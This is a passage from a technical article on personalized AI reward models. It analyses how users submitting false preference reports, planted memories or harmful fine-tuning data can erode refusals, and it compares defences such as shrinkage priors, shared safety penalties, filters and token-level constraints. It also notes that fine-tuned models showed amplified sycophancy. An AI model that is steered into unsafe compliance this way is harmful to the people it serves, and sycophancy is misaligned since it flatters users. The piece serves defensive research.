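On TL;DR, individual models did not lose safety or reasoning accuracy, but they also did not get better at predicting users' choices. On the other two datasets, they predicted choices 15 points better than the starting model, but safety fell by 4 points on PersonalLLM and 10 on P-SOUPS. Reasoning accuracy hardly changed on PersonalLLM and fell by 7 points on P-SOUPS.

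The abstract says that personalization can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment". The individual models' scores don't support this figure. Their largest loss in safety was 10 points, and their only 20-point loss was in chat. Another personalized design, a single model that received each user's ID along with the prompt, lost 22 points on safety and 30 on reasoning with P-SOUPS. But it predicted those users' choices no better than chance, so it was hardly personalized.

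The pooled models lost more safety than the individual ones on all three datasets, so adapting to one person can't be the only cause of the loss. Contradictory labels may be a bigger cause, at least on P-SOUPS, where the pooled model was trained on data from users with opposite preferences.

Fine-tuning on style preferences can still move a model in a direction that harms safety. The P-SOUPS users differed only in expertise, informativeness and style, yet fitting models to their preferences raised the share of wrong safety judgments from 8% to 18%. But Dong and colleagues neither penalized the models for moving away from the starting model nor reported how far they moved, so the result doesn't show how much a small deviation would harm safety.

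It also covers only reward models, so it doesn't measure how often a policy trained on their scores would answer a restricted request. Even the starting score of 92% may overstate reliability on safety, since *Reward Auditor* (2025) found nearly all the reward models it examined unreliable on the safety parts of two newer benchmarks.

### Harmless memories and harmful answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the RewardBench comparison in 2026, but Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, studied the same question for assistants that personalize through memory. They gave five language models conversation histories about ordinary topics such as hobbies, work and future plans. Five memory systems stored these histories and retrieved three memories for each request. The researchers sent the same harmful requests with and without memory, and an automatic judge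 counted the harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memory raised the average rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations, with relative increases of 16% to 244%. Guo and colleagues argue that this happens because personal context makes a harmful request look legitimate. In one of their examples, the memory includes the user's interest in hiking, so the model treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

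Guo and colleagues tested this by adding conversations on one theme at a time, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some users' histories. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme. The content of the memories therefore mattered more than their number, and limiting how much text the system retrieves would not be enough. Systems that stored more abstract memories tended to do less damage. Having the model check whether personal context was making a harmful request seem acceptable also reduced the problem.

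Memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a cap on distance in weight space would not have prevented these changes in behavior. Nobody in the experiment was trying to manipulate the assistant, whereas a false reporter could mention a suitable job or hobby for weeks before making a request. The models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so current rates may differ.

### Shrinking harder where users agree

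Weight-based systems can take the direction of a deviation into account because a hierarchical prior pulls hardest on the weights that differ least between people (see the section on priors). If the compliance weight is one of these, the prior makes it harder to move than the style weights.

This protection wears off as reports accumulate. The table compares population variances of 1 and 0.01 for a user who always gives the highest rating on a scale from −3 to 3, with a noise variance of 10 and β = 0.5.

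| Reports on compliance | w, variance 1 | Restricted answer, variance 1 | w, variance 0.01 | Restricted answer, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 5.2% | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| 90 | 0.90 | 18% | 0.08 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 28% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 29% | 0.91 | 19% |

A narrow prior therefore needs a cap on the number of reports. If only ninety reports count, the user can move compliance by at most 0.25, and the probability of the restricted answer stays below 0.2%.

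The company also has to make the right direction narrow. So far the restricted answer has differed from a refusal only in compliance. Suppose it is also one unit blunter, as in earlier sections, so that v = (1, 1) for bluntness and compliance. A user can then leave compliance alone, move bluntness by 2 and again raise the restricted answer to 5.2%. If Σ is the prior's covariance matrix, the variance that matters is that of the reward gap itself,

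vᵀΣv.

With variances of 1 and 0.01 and no correlation, this equals 1.01, so the narrow prior on compliance barely limits the gap.

Now suppose that people who like blunt responses still want restricted requests refused. In this model, their compliance weights must be low enough to cancel their taste for bluntness. The two weights might have variances of 1 and 1.01 and a covariance of −1. People differ about as much on compliance as on bluntness, yet the variance of the gap is only 1 + 1.01 − 2 = 0.01. When a user reports a taste for bluntness, this prior lowers their compliance weight by as much as it raises their bluntness weight, so harmless responses can become blunter without any gain for the restricted answer.

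To learn this covariance, the company needs data on how people judge responses to restricted requests, which choices about ordinary prompts won't provide. The value of v also differs between restricted requests. With enough requests, these values may together cover most of the directions in which users' styles differ, leaving little room for personalization.

Estimating the variance from users' reports creates another weakness. Suppose 99% of accounts have compliance weights with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and the other 1% belong to false reporters with a weight of 3. The overall variance is then about 0.1, ten times higher, which raises the shrinkage weight on ninety reports from 0.08 to 0.47 for every user. A company can prevent this by setting the variance itself or estimating it from a verified panel.

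### Taking safety out of the personal reward

A designer can also write the reward as

r(x, y) = personal part + shared part,

and let a user's reports change only the personal part. Suppose the personal part always lies between −3 and 3, and the shared part subtracts K from any restricted answer. With K = 7, the restricted answer always scores at least 1 less than any permitted response, whatever the user reports. At β = 0.5, its probability falls from 0.1% to 0.014% or less. Without a bound on the personal part, a user who inflated the restricted answer's advantage to 10 would overcome the penalty and raise its probability to 29%. The shared part also has to recognize restricted answers correctly, because any it misses carry no penalty.

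*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses the same split to learn shared safety standards from many people's choices. Suppose people compare sequences of L actions, and each action's personal reward is at most M in size. If every unsafe action carries a penalty greater than 2LM, everyone prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. A single reward model trained on unlimited choices from these people then also ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one.

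But that reward model also reflects the preferences of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of behaviors that the crowd would approve of, freeze them, and limit learning on a new task to choosing among them, instead of adding the reward model to the new task's reward. A personalized assistant built this way would choose only among behaviors from which the company had already removed the dangerous ones.

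On six simulated control tasks, such as running without entering forbidden areas, the method's two versions had 2% to 3% of the safety violations of a policy trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% to 93% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weight did worse on average, with 5% of the violations and 82% of the reward.

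Their language test was much simpler, with one question and three categories of response, each in a safe and a harmful version. The method chose no harmful responses, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a system that ignored safety. In all these tests, every simulated user had the same safety standard. When Lin and Brown randomly flipped some labels in the control tasks, safety got worse. They acknowledge that real feedback may be intentionally misleading, but didn't test coordinated false reports.

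*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests two other safeguards but tests neither. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives each user a weighted combination of shared reward functions. The starting weights are trained so that a few examples are enough to fit them to a new person. Cai, Li and colleagues measured how well the method predicts people's choices, and they state that it does not explicitly enforce safety.

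One of their suggestions is to add a global safety constraint to this training. For example, training could add a penalty whenever a training user's fitted reward ranks a harmful response above a safe one. This would encourage safe starting weights, but it wouldn't constrain the weights fitted to a new user whose reports differ from those in training. If one shared function scores safe responses higher, a user who drives its weight below zero reverses that preference. The company would still have to check or limit the weights after fitting them.

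The other suggestion is to pass the personalized model's output through a shared safety filter. Because the filter doesn't learn from the user, their reports can't weaken it. Suppose adaptation has raised the probability of the restricted answer to 5.2% and the filter catches 95% of these answers. The user then gets one on 0.26% of attempts and has a 23% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts. If the filter's mistakes follow a pattern, a persistent user can succeed more often by finding wordings it misses.

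### Constraints on particular tokens

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the first few tokens often determine whether it refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. After six training steps, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

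The researchers then changed the training objective so that the model learns more slowly once a token's probability has moved away from its original value. If a token has become c times as likely as in the original model, the objective multiplies its gradient by

2 / (1 + c^β_t),

where β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as before, training pushes it up with only 2% of the usual force if β_t is 2, but with 89% if β_t is 0.1. The body of a response can therefore adapt while its opening stays close to the original.

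After training on the harmful examples, Llama answered 4.6% of harmful requests with the constraint and 88.9% without it, and a Gemma model answered 1.9% and 81.6%. This directly tested the constraint against a hostile customer, although both models are now old. The constraint slows learning but doesn't stop it, so it doesn't limit what longer training could achieve.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) protect particular tokens throughout the response instead of its beginning. They compare a safety-trained model with its version before safety training and pick the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful requests rose most, such as "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's relative preferences among these tokens near their original values and leaves the rest of the vocabulary mostly unconstrained. They found that an ordinary KL penalty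 on all tokens either failed to preserve refusals or prevented the model from learning its task.

They tested the method on four model families with training data that was up to 10% harmful. Accuracy on the intended tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The models still complied with 6% to 9% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 14% to 30% on another. A user who gives false reports could make much more than 10% of their own model's training data harmful. A constraint on training also cannot prevent the kind of change that Guo and colleagues observed, in which remembered text alters the response without any training.

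### When users agree on something unsafe

Using agreement to decide what to protect assumes that people agree on something safe. If nearly everyone had a compliance weight of 1, a narrow prior would start each new user there and make the restricted answer about seven times as likely as under the base policy. It would also keep cautious users near that weight, so someone who wanted a weight of 0 and sent ninety honest reports would still get 0.92. Lin and Brown's result also implies that the shared reward would be higher for unsafe responses if everyone strongly preferred them.

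People can also disagree for good reasons about what a model should refuse. In the example where 1% of accounts had a compliance weight of 3, those accounts could belong to nurses with questions about overdose thresholds. A prior narrow enough to stop false reporters would also keep the model from meeting the nurses' needs.

A company can base permissions on rules and verified roles instead of inferring them from preferences. *Palette* (2026) takes this approach, treating relaxed safety limits as something to authorize. In the shared-penalty example, the company could set K to zero when verified nurses ask about drug doses and leave it at 7 for everyone else. A nurse's reports would still personalize tone, but nobody's reports would change K. A user who wanted to lower K would need a false credential, because lying about their preferences would not affect it.

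*Palette* also discusses over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it contains words that sound dangerous. Fixing this requires no special permission. If the company corrects it in the base policy, everyone benefits, and users no longer have to train their own models out of it.

Roles don't cover every legitimate need. Someone caring for a sick parent at home may have the same question about doses as a nurse but no license to show. The company could also write a rule that lets the model answer any adult's questions about the safe limits of commonly prescribed drugs. It would have to judge the risk of that rule directly, because the rule isn't shown to be safe by how many people want it or how strongly they want it.

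## How much genuine personalization do the limits cost?

Honest people with unusual tastes lose the most personalization under these limits. Many other users benefit because shrinkage makes estimates of their preferences more accurate. Statisticians developed it for that purpose long before anyone considered it as a defense against manipulation.

### Who gains from shrinkage

Suppose an honest user's true weight lies a distance D from μ, and they send n ratings with noise variance σ². If the system simply uses their average rating, its expected squared error is σ²/n. Shrinkage multiplies the noise by the shrinkage weight w, which makes it smaller, but it also pulls the estimate away from the truth by (1 − w)D on average. The expected squared error becomes

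w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²D².

This is below σ²/n when (1 − w)D² < (1 + w)σ²/n. Substituting w = n/(n + k) and σ² = kτ² gives the break-even condition

D² < τ²(2 + k/n).

*Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) gives a more general error formula that allows for a population mean estimated from a limited number of users. With many users, it leads to the same condition. The table applies it to the running example, where k = 10 and τ² = 1.

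| Reports | Break-even distance | Users beyond it | Error of own average | Error with shrinkage, weight 0 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 0.05% | 10 | 0.08 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.6% | 2 | 0.22 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 11% | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 90 | 1.45 | 15% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

After five reports, users more than two standard deviations from the mean get a less accurate model with shrinkage than they would from their own ratings alone. The honest outlier, with a weight of 2, breaks exactly even. As reports accumulate, shrinkage reduces accuracy for more users, but by a smaller amount for each. It always lowers the average error across the whole population, from 2 to 0.67 after five reports.

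Shrinkage also makes the errors fall mostly in one direction. For a user with a weight of 3, the average of five ratings is typically off by 1.4 in either direction. The shrunken estimate averages 1 and is usually close to that, so this user's model is almost always too polite.

### The Clemente problem

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, showed both sides of this trade-off with baseball data. They predicted the batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) of 18 major-league players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times. They deliberately included an exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, who was then batting .400.

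In a test on the batting averages of 18 baseball players, the amount of shrinkage was estimated from the data, and each player's own early average got a weight of only 0.21. Predictions based on players' own averages alone had 3.5 times the total squared error, and the shrunken predictions were more accurate for 15 of the 18 players. But the shrunken prediction for Clemente was .290, and he went on to hit .346. His early average was too high by .054 and the shrunken prediction was too low by .056, so he needed some shrinkage, though much less than the other players.

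Efron and Morris's remedy, limited translation, shrinks every estimate as before but never moves it more than a fixed distance from the player's own average. A limit of 0.68 standard deviations raises the prediction for Clemente to .351 and keeps 80% of the average benefit of shrinkage. Under full shrinkage, a single player's expected error can be as high as 4.6 times that of their own average, and this limit reduces the maximum to 1.5 times. A looser limit that keeps 90% of the benefit predicted .334 for Clemente and had a lower total error on these players than full shrinkage.

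The rule did worse for Thurman Munson, who hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterward. Full shrinkage predicted .244, while limited translation with the 0.68 limit predicted .218. Both players had extreme early records, one mostly because of ability and the other mostly because of bad luck, and 45 at-bats were too few to distinguish ability from luck. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but a rule based only on reports lacks that kind of outside information.

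Ghosh and colleagues extend limited translation to people with several weights each. Their rule measures how far a person's whole list of weights is from the average and reduces the shrinkage once this distance passes a threshold. In their example with three weights, giving up 10% of the average benefit is enough to keep the expected error bounded for people far from the average.

A heavy-tailed prior, described in the section on caps, can have a similar effect. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reanalyzed the same players and found that a double-exponential prior behaves much like limited translation. A Cauchy prior, with its even heavier tails, raised the prediction for Clemente to .314 and lowered the mean squared error by 5% compared with a normal prior. But the normal prior scored slightly better on two standard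 criteria for comparing models, so a company that chose its prior by those criteria might not notice how much personalization its unusual users were losing.

Clemente had to hit the ball to earn an average of .400, whereas a false reporter can produce an equally extreme record by clicking.

### A penalty on the absolute deviation

The simplest rule of this kind replaces the squared penalty on the personal deviation with its absolute value. For a single report x with unit noise variance, the system minimizes

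(x − θ)²/2 + λ|θ − μ|.

The penalty now pulls toward μ with the same force λ at any distance. The estimate is therefore the report moved toward μ by λ, or μ itself if the report is closer than that. With μ = 0, λ = 1 and unit variances, the results are:

| Report | Squared penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Squared penalty with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
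| 10 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

The absolute-value penalty limits how far the population can move the estimate from a user's report, whereas the Huber loss from the section on caps limits how far a report can move the estimate from the population. Under the absolute-value penalty, an honest user who reports 10 gets a model at 9, while one who reports 1 gets no personalization. A manipulator who wants a model at 9 therefore needs to report only 10, compared with 18 under the squared penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the reports, it limits the pull toward the average for honest users and manipulators alike.

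With more reports, a system can set the shift to c standard errors of the user's own average. The expected squared error is then at most (1 + c²) times that of the average, however unusual the user is. With five reports and c = 1, this error never exceeds 4 in the running example. The error of linear shrinkage exceeds 4 for users more than about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean and keeps growing with distance.

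Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, fit many people's models together with this penalty. For estimating averages, the center μ becomes a Huber estimate computed from users' own averages, so an extreme user can pull on it with only limited force. Each personal estimate stays within λ of that user's own average. (Duan and Wang divide the data term by n, so their λ is the size of the shift itself.)

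Their guarantee covers m users with n reports each and noise variance 1. All but a share ε of the users have true weights within δ of a common value, and the rest can be anywhere. If λ is a suitable multiple of √(log m / n), the average squared error is, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms, at most

1/(mn) + min(δ², 1/n) + ε/n.

If everyone is alike, only the 1/(mn) term remains, as if the system had pooled all the data. If people differ a lot, the error is about 1/n, as if it had fitted each person separately. The system doesn't require the values of δ or ε in advance. Each unusual user's error is at most a constant times √(log m / n), which is not much worse than if the system had fitted that user alone. The guarantee for the similar users holds however someone corrupts the unusual users' data. A manipulator can therefore still steer their own model but can't do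 much damage to other people's.

The constants in the proof are too conservative to use directly. With 10,000 users, a noise variance of 10 and a failure probability of about 14%, the theorem's λ is 90/√n. The honest outlier would then usually get the plain population model until they had sent about 2,000 reports. Duan and Wang recommend treating the constant as a tuning parameter.

### Do real users differ enough to measure?

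So far we have assumed that people's tastes differ by a known amount. If they hardly differ, strong shrinkage removes little genuine personalization. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tested this on real people's choices.

The method starts from a frozen reward model that turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers. It learns a few shared directions V in that space and gives each user weights μ + δ_u on them. Let Δ be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' numbers. With N users and |D| recorded choices in total, the system minimizes

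−(1/|D|) Σ log σ(Δ · V(μ + δ_u)) + λ_pop‖Vμ‖² + λ_δ(1/N) Σ‖Vδ_u‖².

The penalties are ridge (squared) penalties, with separate strengths for the population and personal parts. Setting every personal term δ_u to zero after fitting leaves a single population model, so the researchers could measure what the personal terms contributed.

The analysis used 1,029 participants from PRISM, which covers value-laden conversations, and 200 people from Community Alignment, which has more data per person (a median of 225 choices in this sample). On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. The population part accounted for the whole gain, since removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise.

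The researchers tried nine values of λ_δ from 0 to 16 to check whether too much shrinkage had caused this. The personal terms made no measurable difference at any value, including zero. They also didn't help the 37 people with at least 250 choices. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

The researchers also tested adaptation to new users. They fitted the shared parts to 140 people and then learned only δ_u for 60 others:

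| Choices from the new user | Original reward model | Population model | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adaptation never beat the population model. With few choices, the personal terms mostly fitted noise.

A null result like this could also occur if the method can't detect personal tastes. To check, the researchers created 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes, all of whom judged the same responses. Personal directions predicted 91% of these users' choices, compared with 52% for a single global direction. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, which half the users held and the other half opposed. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per user for the method to detect a strong preference of that kind.

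A user's data may still be too limited to reveal a weak preference. The artificial preferences in the experiments were strong and easy to express as directions in the reward model's representation, while real tastes may depend on the topic or on details that the frozen model doesn't represent. The experiments used only one such model. Even under these conditions, the method matched only about half of the artificial users to their own direction.

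An average can also hide large effects on a few people or a few questions. If 2% of users gained five percentage points each, average accuracy would rise by only 0.1 points, which these tests could not have detected. Many comparisons may not involve personal taste, so *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* keeps only PRISM questions that a language model rates as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which several automatic judges disagree. Repeating the test on such a subset would be more informative.

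*PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people judging blind consistently preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM. But the fine-tuning also amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may appeal to many people in a short test, so this preference is weak evidence that the models had captured individual tastes.

The null result makes it hard to assume that personalization is valuable just because a benchmark with simulated users rewards it. Dong and colleagues' individual reward models, described in the previous section, likewise got better at predicting the choices of simulated users but not those of real annotators. Technical errors can also create false gains. The paper reporting the null result also found that published code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method, formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones. Correcting this reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

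On these two datasets, a company could have shrunk every personal reward model all the way to the population model without measurably reducing average accuracy. It is unknown whether the few people with very unusual tastes would have lost anything.

### When a model ignores the user by accident

A system can also lose personalization without anyone choosing a strong limit. In the variational models described earlier, this happens through posterior collapse, in which the reward model learns not to use z, the latent vector that the encoder computes from a user's choices.

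Kim and Kim trace this to two causes. People's choices are noisy and hard to compress, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, and can predict most choices well enough without z. Once the reward model stops using z, the encoder can match its prior exactly, which reduces the KL penalty to zero, and nothing in the training objective pushes it to encode information about the user again. Users with different preferences formed separate clusters in the latent space on a simple dataset about pets, but merged into one cluster on a more varied dataset with two or four types of user.

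A collapsed model resists manipulation perfectly because no report changes its rewards, so it would score better than any other model on a test that measured only I_own. A company should therefore also check that the model responds to honest reports. An easy way to check is Kim and Kim's test, which reverses all of a user's choices.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, builds the same test into training. For each real user, the system creates an imaginary one with every choice reversed. If m and ℓ are the encoder's means and log variances for the real user, training adds the penalty

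½(1 + cos(m, m_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where η sets the relative importance of the two terms. The penalty is zero when the two users have opposite means and identical variances. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same output, so both cosines are 1 and the penalty is 1.

The method has two other parts. One reshapes the normal distribution over z into a more flexible one. It shifts the distribution using the information that reverses under the swap, and rescales it using the information that stays the same. The other part lets z affect the reward more when the user's choices give a clear signal, and less when they don't. In Kim and Kim's experiments, the full method reduced collapse and predicted preferences more accurately. The full method also makes the model more responsive to any consistent record, so a user who consistently reports false preferences also regains influence.

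### More uniform models

Even when shrinkage improves the average user's model, it makes users' models more alike. In the running example, the variance of the fitted weights across users is wτ², which after five reports is one third of the variance of people's actual tastes. About one person in 22 has a true weight above 2 or below −2, but only about one fitted model in 1,900 does.

*To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) proves a similar result for recommendations. In its model, a system observes a noisy version of a user's tastes and recommends the closest item. With shrinkage, the recommended items always vary less across users, and people with tastes near the average get more accurate recommendations than people with tastes far from it. If tastes have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, the recommended items have variance 1.5 without shrinkage and 0.67 with it. But some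 of the variance without shrinkage is error, since the tastes themselves have variance 1.

Chang and Ugander also ran simulations with preferences fitted to about a million movie ratings. Average error was lowest when the system moved each estimate about 40% of the way toward the mean. The recommended movies became steadily more similar as shrinkage increased, even below that level. A company that tunes shrinkage only for average accuracy would therefore make its recommendations more uniform without noticing.

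The effect reverses when people search for themselves. Someone who knows their own tastes but has only a rough idea of each movie will assume that an extreme-looking movie is probably less extreme than it seems, so they choose more extreme movies, and choices vary more across people. This suggests that letting users choose a style directly would preserve more variety than inferring it from noisy ratings. But the model covers only a single choice and leaves out how people's tastes change in response to what they see.

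Training one policy for many kinds of user can also favor common preferences. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) study GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. GRPO generates a batch of responses to a prompt and scores each one by subtracting the batch's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the batch's standard deviation. They argue that this scoring acts as "statistical shrinkage toward the dominant preference mode" because it ignores how rewards normally differ between kinds of user.

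Their alternative, Personalized GRPO, compares each response with the past rewards of the user's preference group. Suppose responses for one group have averaged a reward of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new batch averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under GRPO, a response with a reward of 0.25 gets a score of (0.25 − 0.2)/0.05 = +1 because it is above the batch average. Under Personalized GRPO, it gets (0.25 − 0.3)/0.1 = −0.5 because it is below the group's past average.

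The personalized version of GRPO correctly predicted which of four movies a user would watch next 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO. Ten groups worked better than one, but randomly assigned groups gave no benefit. In two other tasks, on music and book reviews, a language model judged the personalized version's text better for every group. These gains are modest. Most of the results are averages, so they give only limited evidence that people with rare preferences gained the most.

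### Lowering the cost

The success of meaningful groups suggests shrinking each user's estimate toward the average for similar users. Suppose 90% of users belong to a group whose average weight on bluntness is −0.2, and 10% to a group that averages 1.8. The population still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the variance within each group is 0.64. If the honest outlier belongs to the blunter group, their expected estimate after five reports is 1.85, instead of 0.67 with shrinkage toward the population mean.

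If the system wrongly places the outlier in the larger group, the expected estimate falls to 0.33, which is worse than having no groups. Duan and Wang's method can also use several group centers, and its absolute-value penalty limits how far a wrong center can pull a user's estimate.

Groups also make manipulation easier. Joining the blunter group moves a user's model to 1.8 before they have sent any ratings, and with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 this raises the probability of the restricted answer from 0.1% to 3.5%. Wang, Peters and colleagues recommend letting people see and change their group, which is fair to honest users but makes it even easier for a manipulator to switch. If the system infers groups from reports instead, a patient user can imitate a typical member. A few fake members can also move a small group's average. Group anchors are therefore safest when they differ only on features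 that don't affect refusals.

A company could also loosen the prior on harmless features and keep it tight on the rest. Raising the prior variance on bluntness from 1 to 10 lowers k to 1, so five reports carry a weight of 0.83. The table compares this with the other options after five reports. The error columns assume that users rate honestly and that the limits of the scale don't clip their ratings. The last column assumes a manipulator who always gives the highest rating, 3.

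| Rule | Error, weight 0 | Error, weight 2 | Error, weight 3 | Restricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| Shrinkage, k = 10 | 0.22 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.7% |
| Looser shrinkage, k = 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 13% |
| Absolute-value penalty, shift of one standard error | 0.30 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.3% |
| Group anchors, honest users correctly assigned | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 6.2% |

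Looser shrinkage helps the outlier somewhat but makes the typical user's model much noisier. Accurate groups help everyone, but here they also make the restricted answer almost nine times as likely as it is under ordinary shrinkage.

All the probabilities in the table assume that the restricted answer is one unit blunter than a refusal. If bluntness had nothing to do with refusals, loosening its limit would be safe. In practice, a feature may have an effect that seems negligible. Suppose each unit of a style feature raises the restricted answer's reward by only 0.1, and the company allows a deviation of 3. A manipulator who pushes one such feature to its limit raises the probability to just 0.18%, but pushing ten to their limits raises the reward by 3 and the probability to 29%. The company therefore needs a limit on the features' combined effect as well as on each feature.

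Limits can also relax as a user provides consistent evidence. Shrinkage already does this to some extent, because w grows with the number of reports. *PEBS* (2026), which shrinks estimates of how individual raters use the rating scale, writes the weight as τ²/(τ² + V), where V is the variance of the error in the rater's own estimate, so a rater with more precise data keeps more of their own estimate. But if a system calculates V from the scatter of a user's ratings, someone who sends five identical ratings appears to have no error and gets a weight of 1. An honest user in the running example, whose ratings typically vary by about 3.2, gets a much lower weight. The company can prevent this by using a noise variance estimated from many users.

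The company could instead require consistency over time. Suppose the cap on a user's deviation starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for each month of consistent reports, up to 3. The honest outlier needs four months to reach a weight of 2. A false reporter who stays consistent for eight months reaches the full cap of 3 and has a 29% chance of getting the restricted answer on each attempt. The delay deters people in a hurry and gives the company time to notice a pattern, but it also makes honest newcomers wait.

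The allowance should also apply only to the feature the user has reported on. With one cap on the whole deviation, someone could build up a larger allowance through months of sincere reports about brevity and then use it to increase compliance. Even with separate caps, a patient manipulator eventually reaches the highest value the rule permits, so for any feature that affects refusals, that value has to be one the company would accept on a user's first day.
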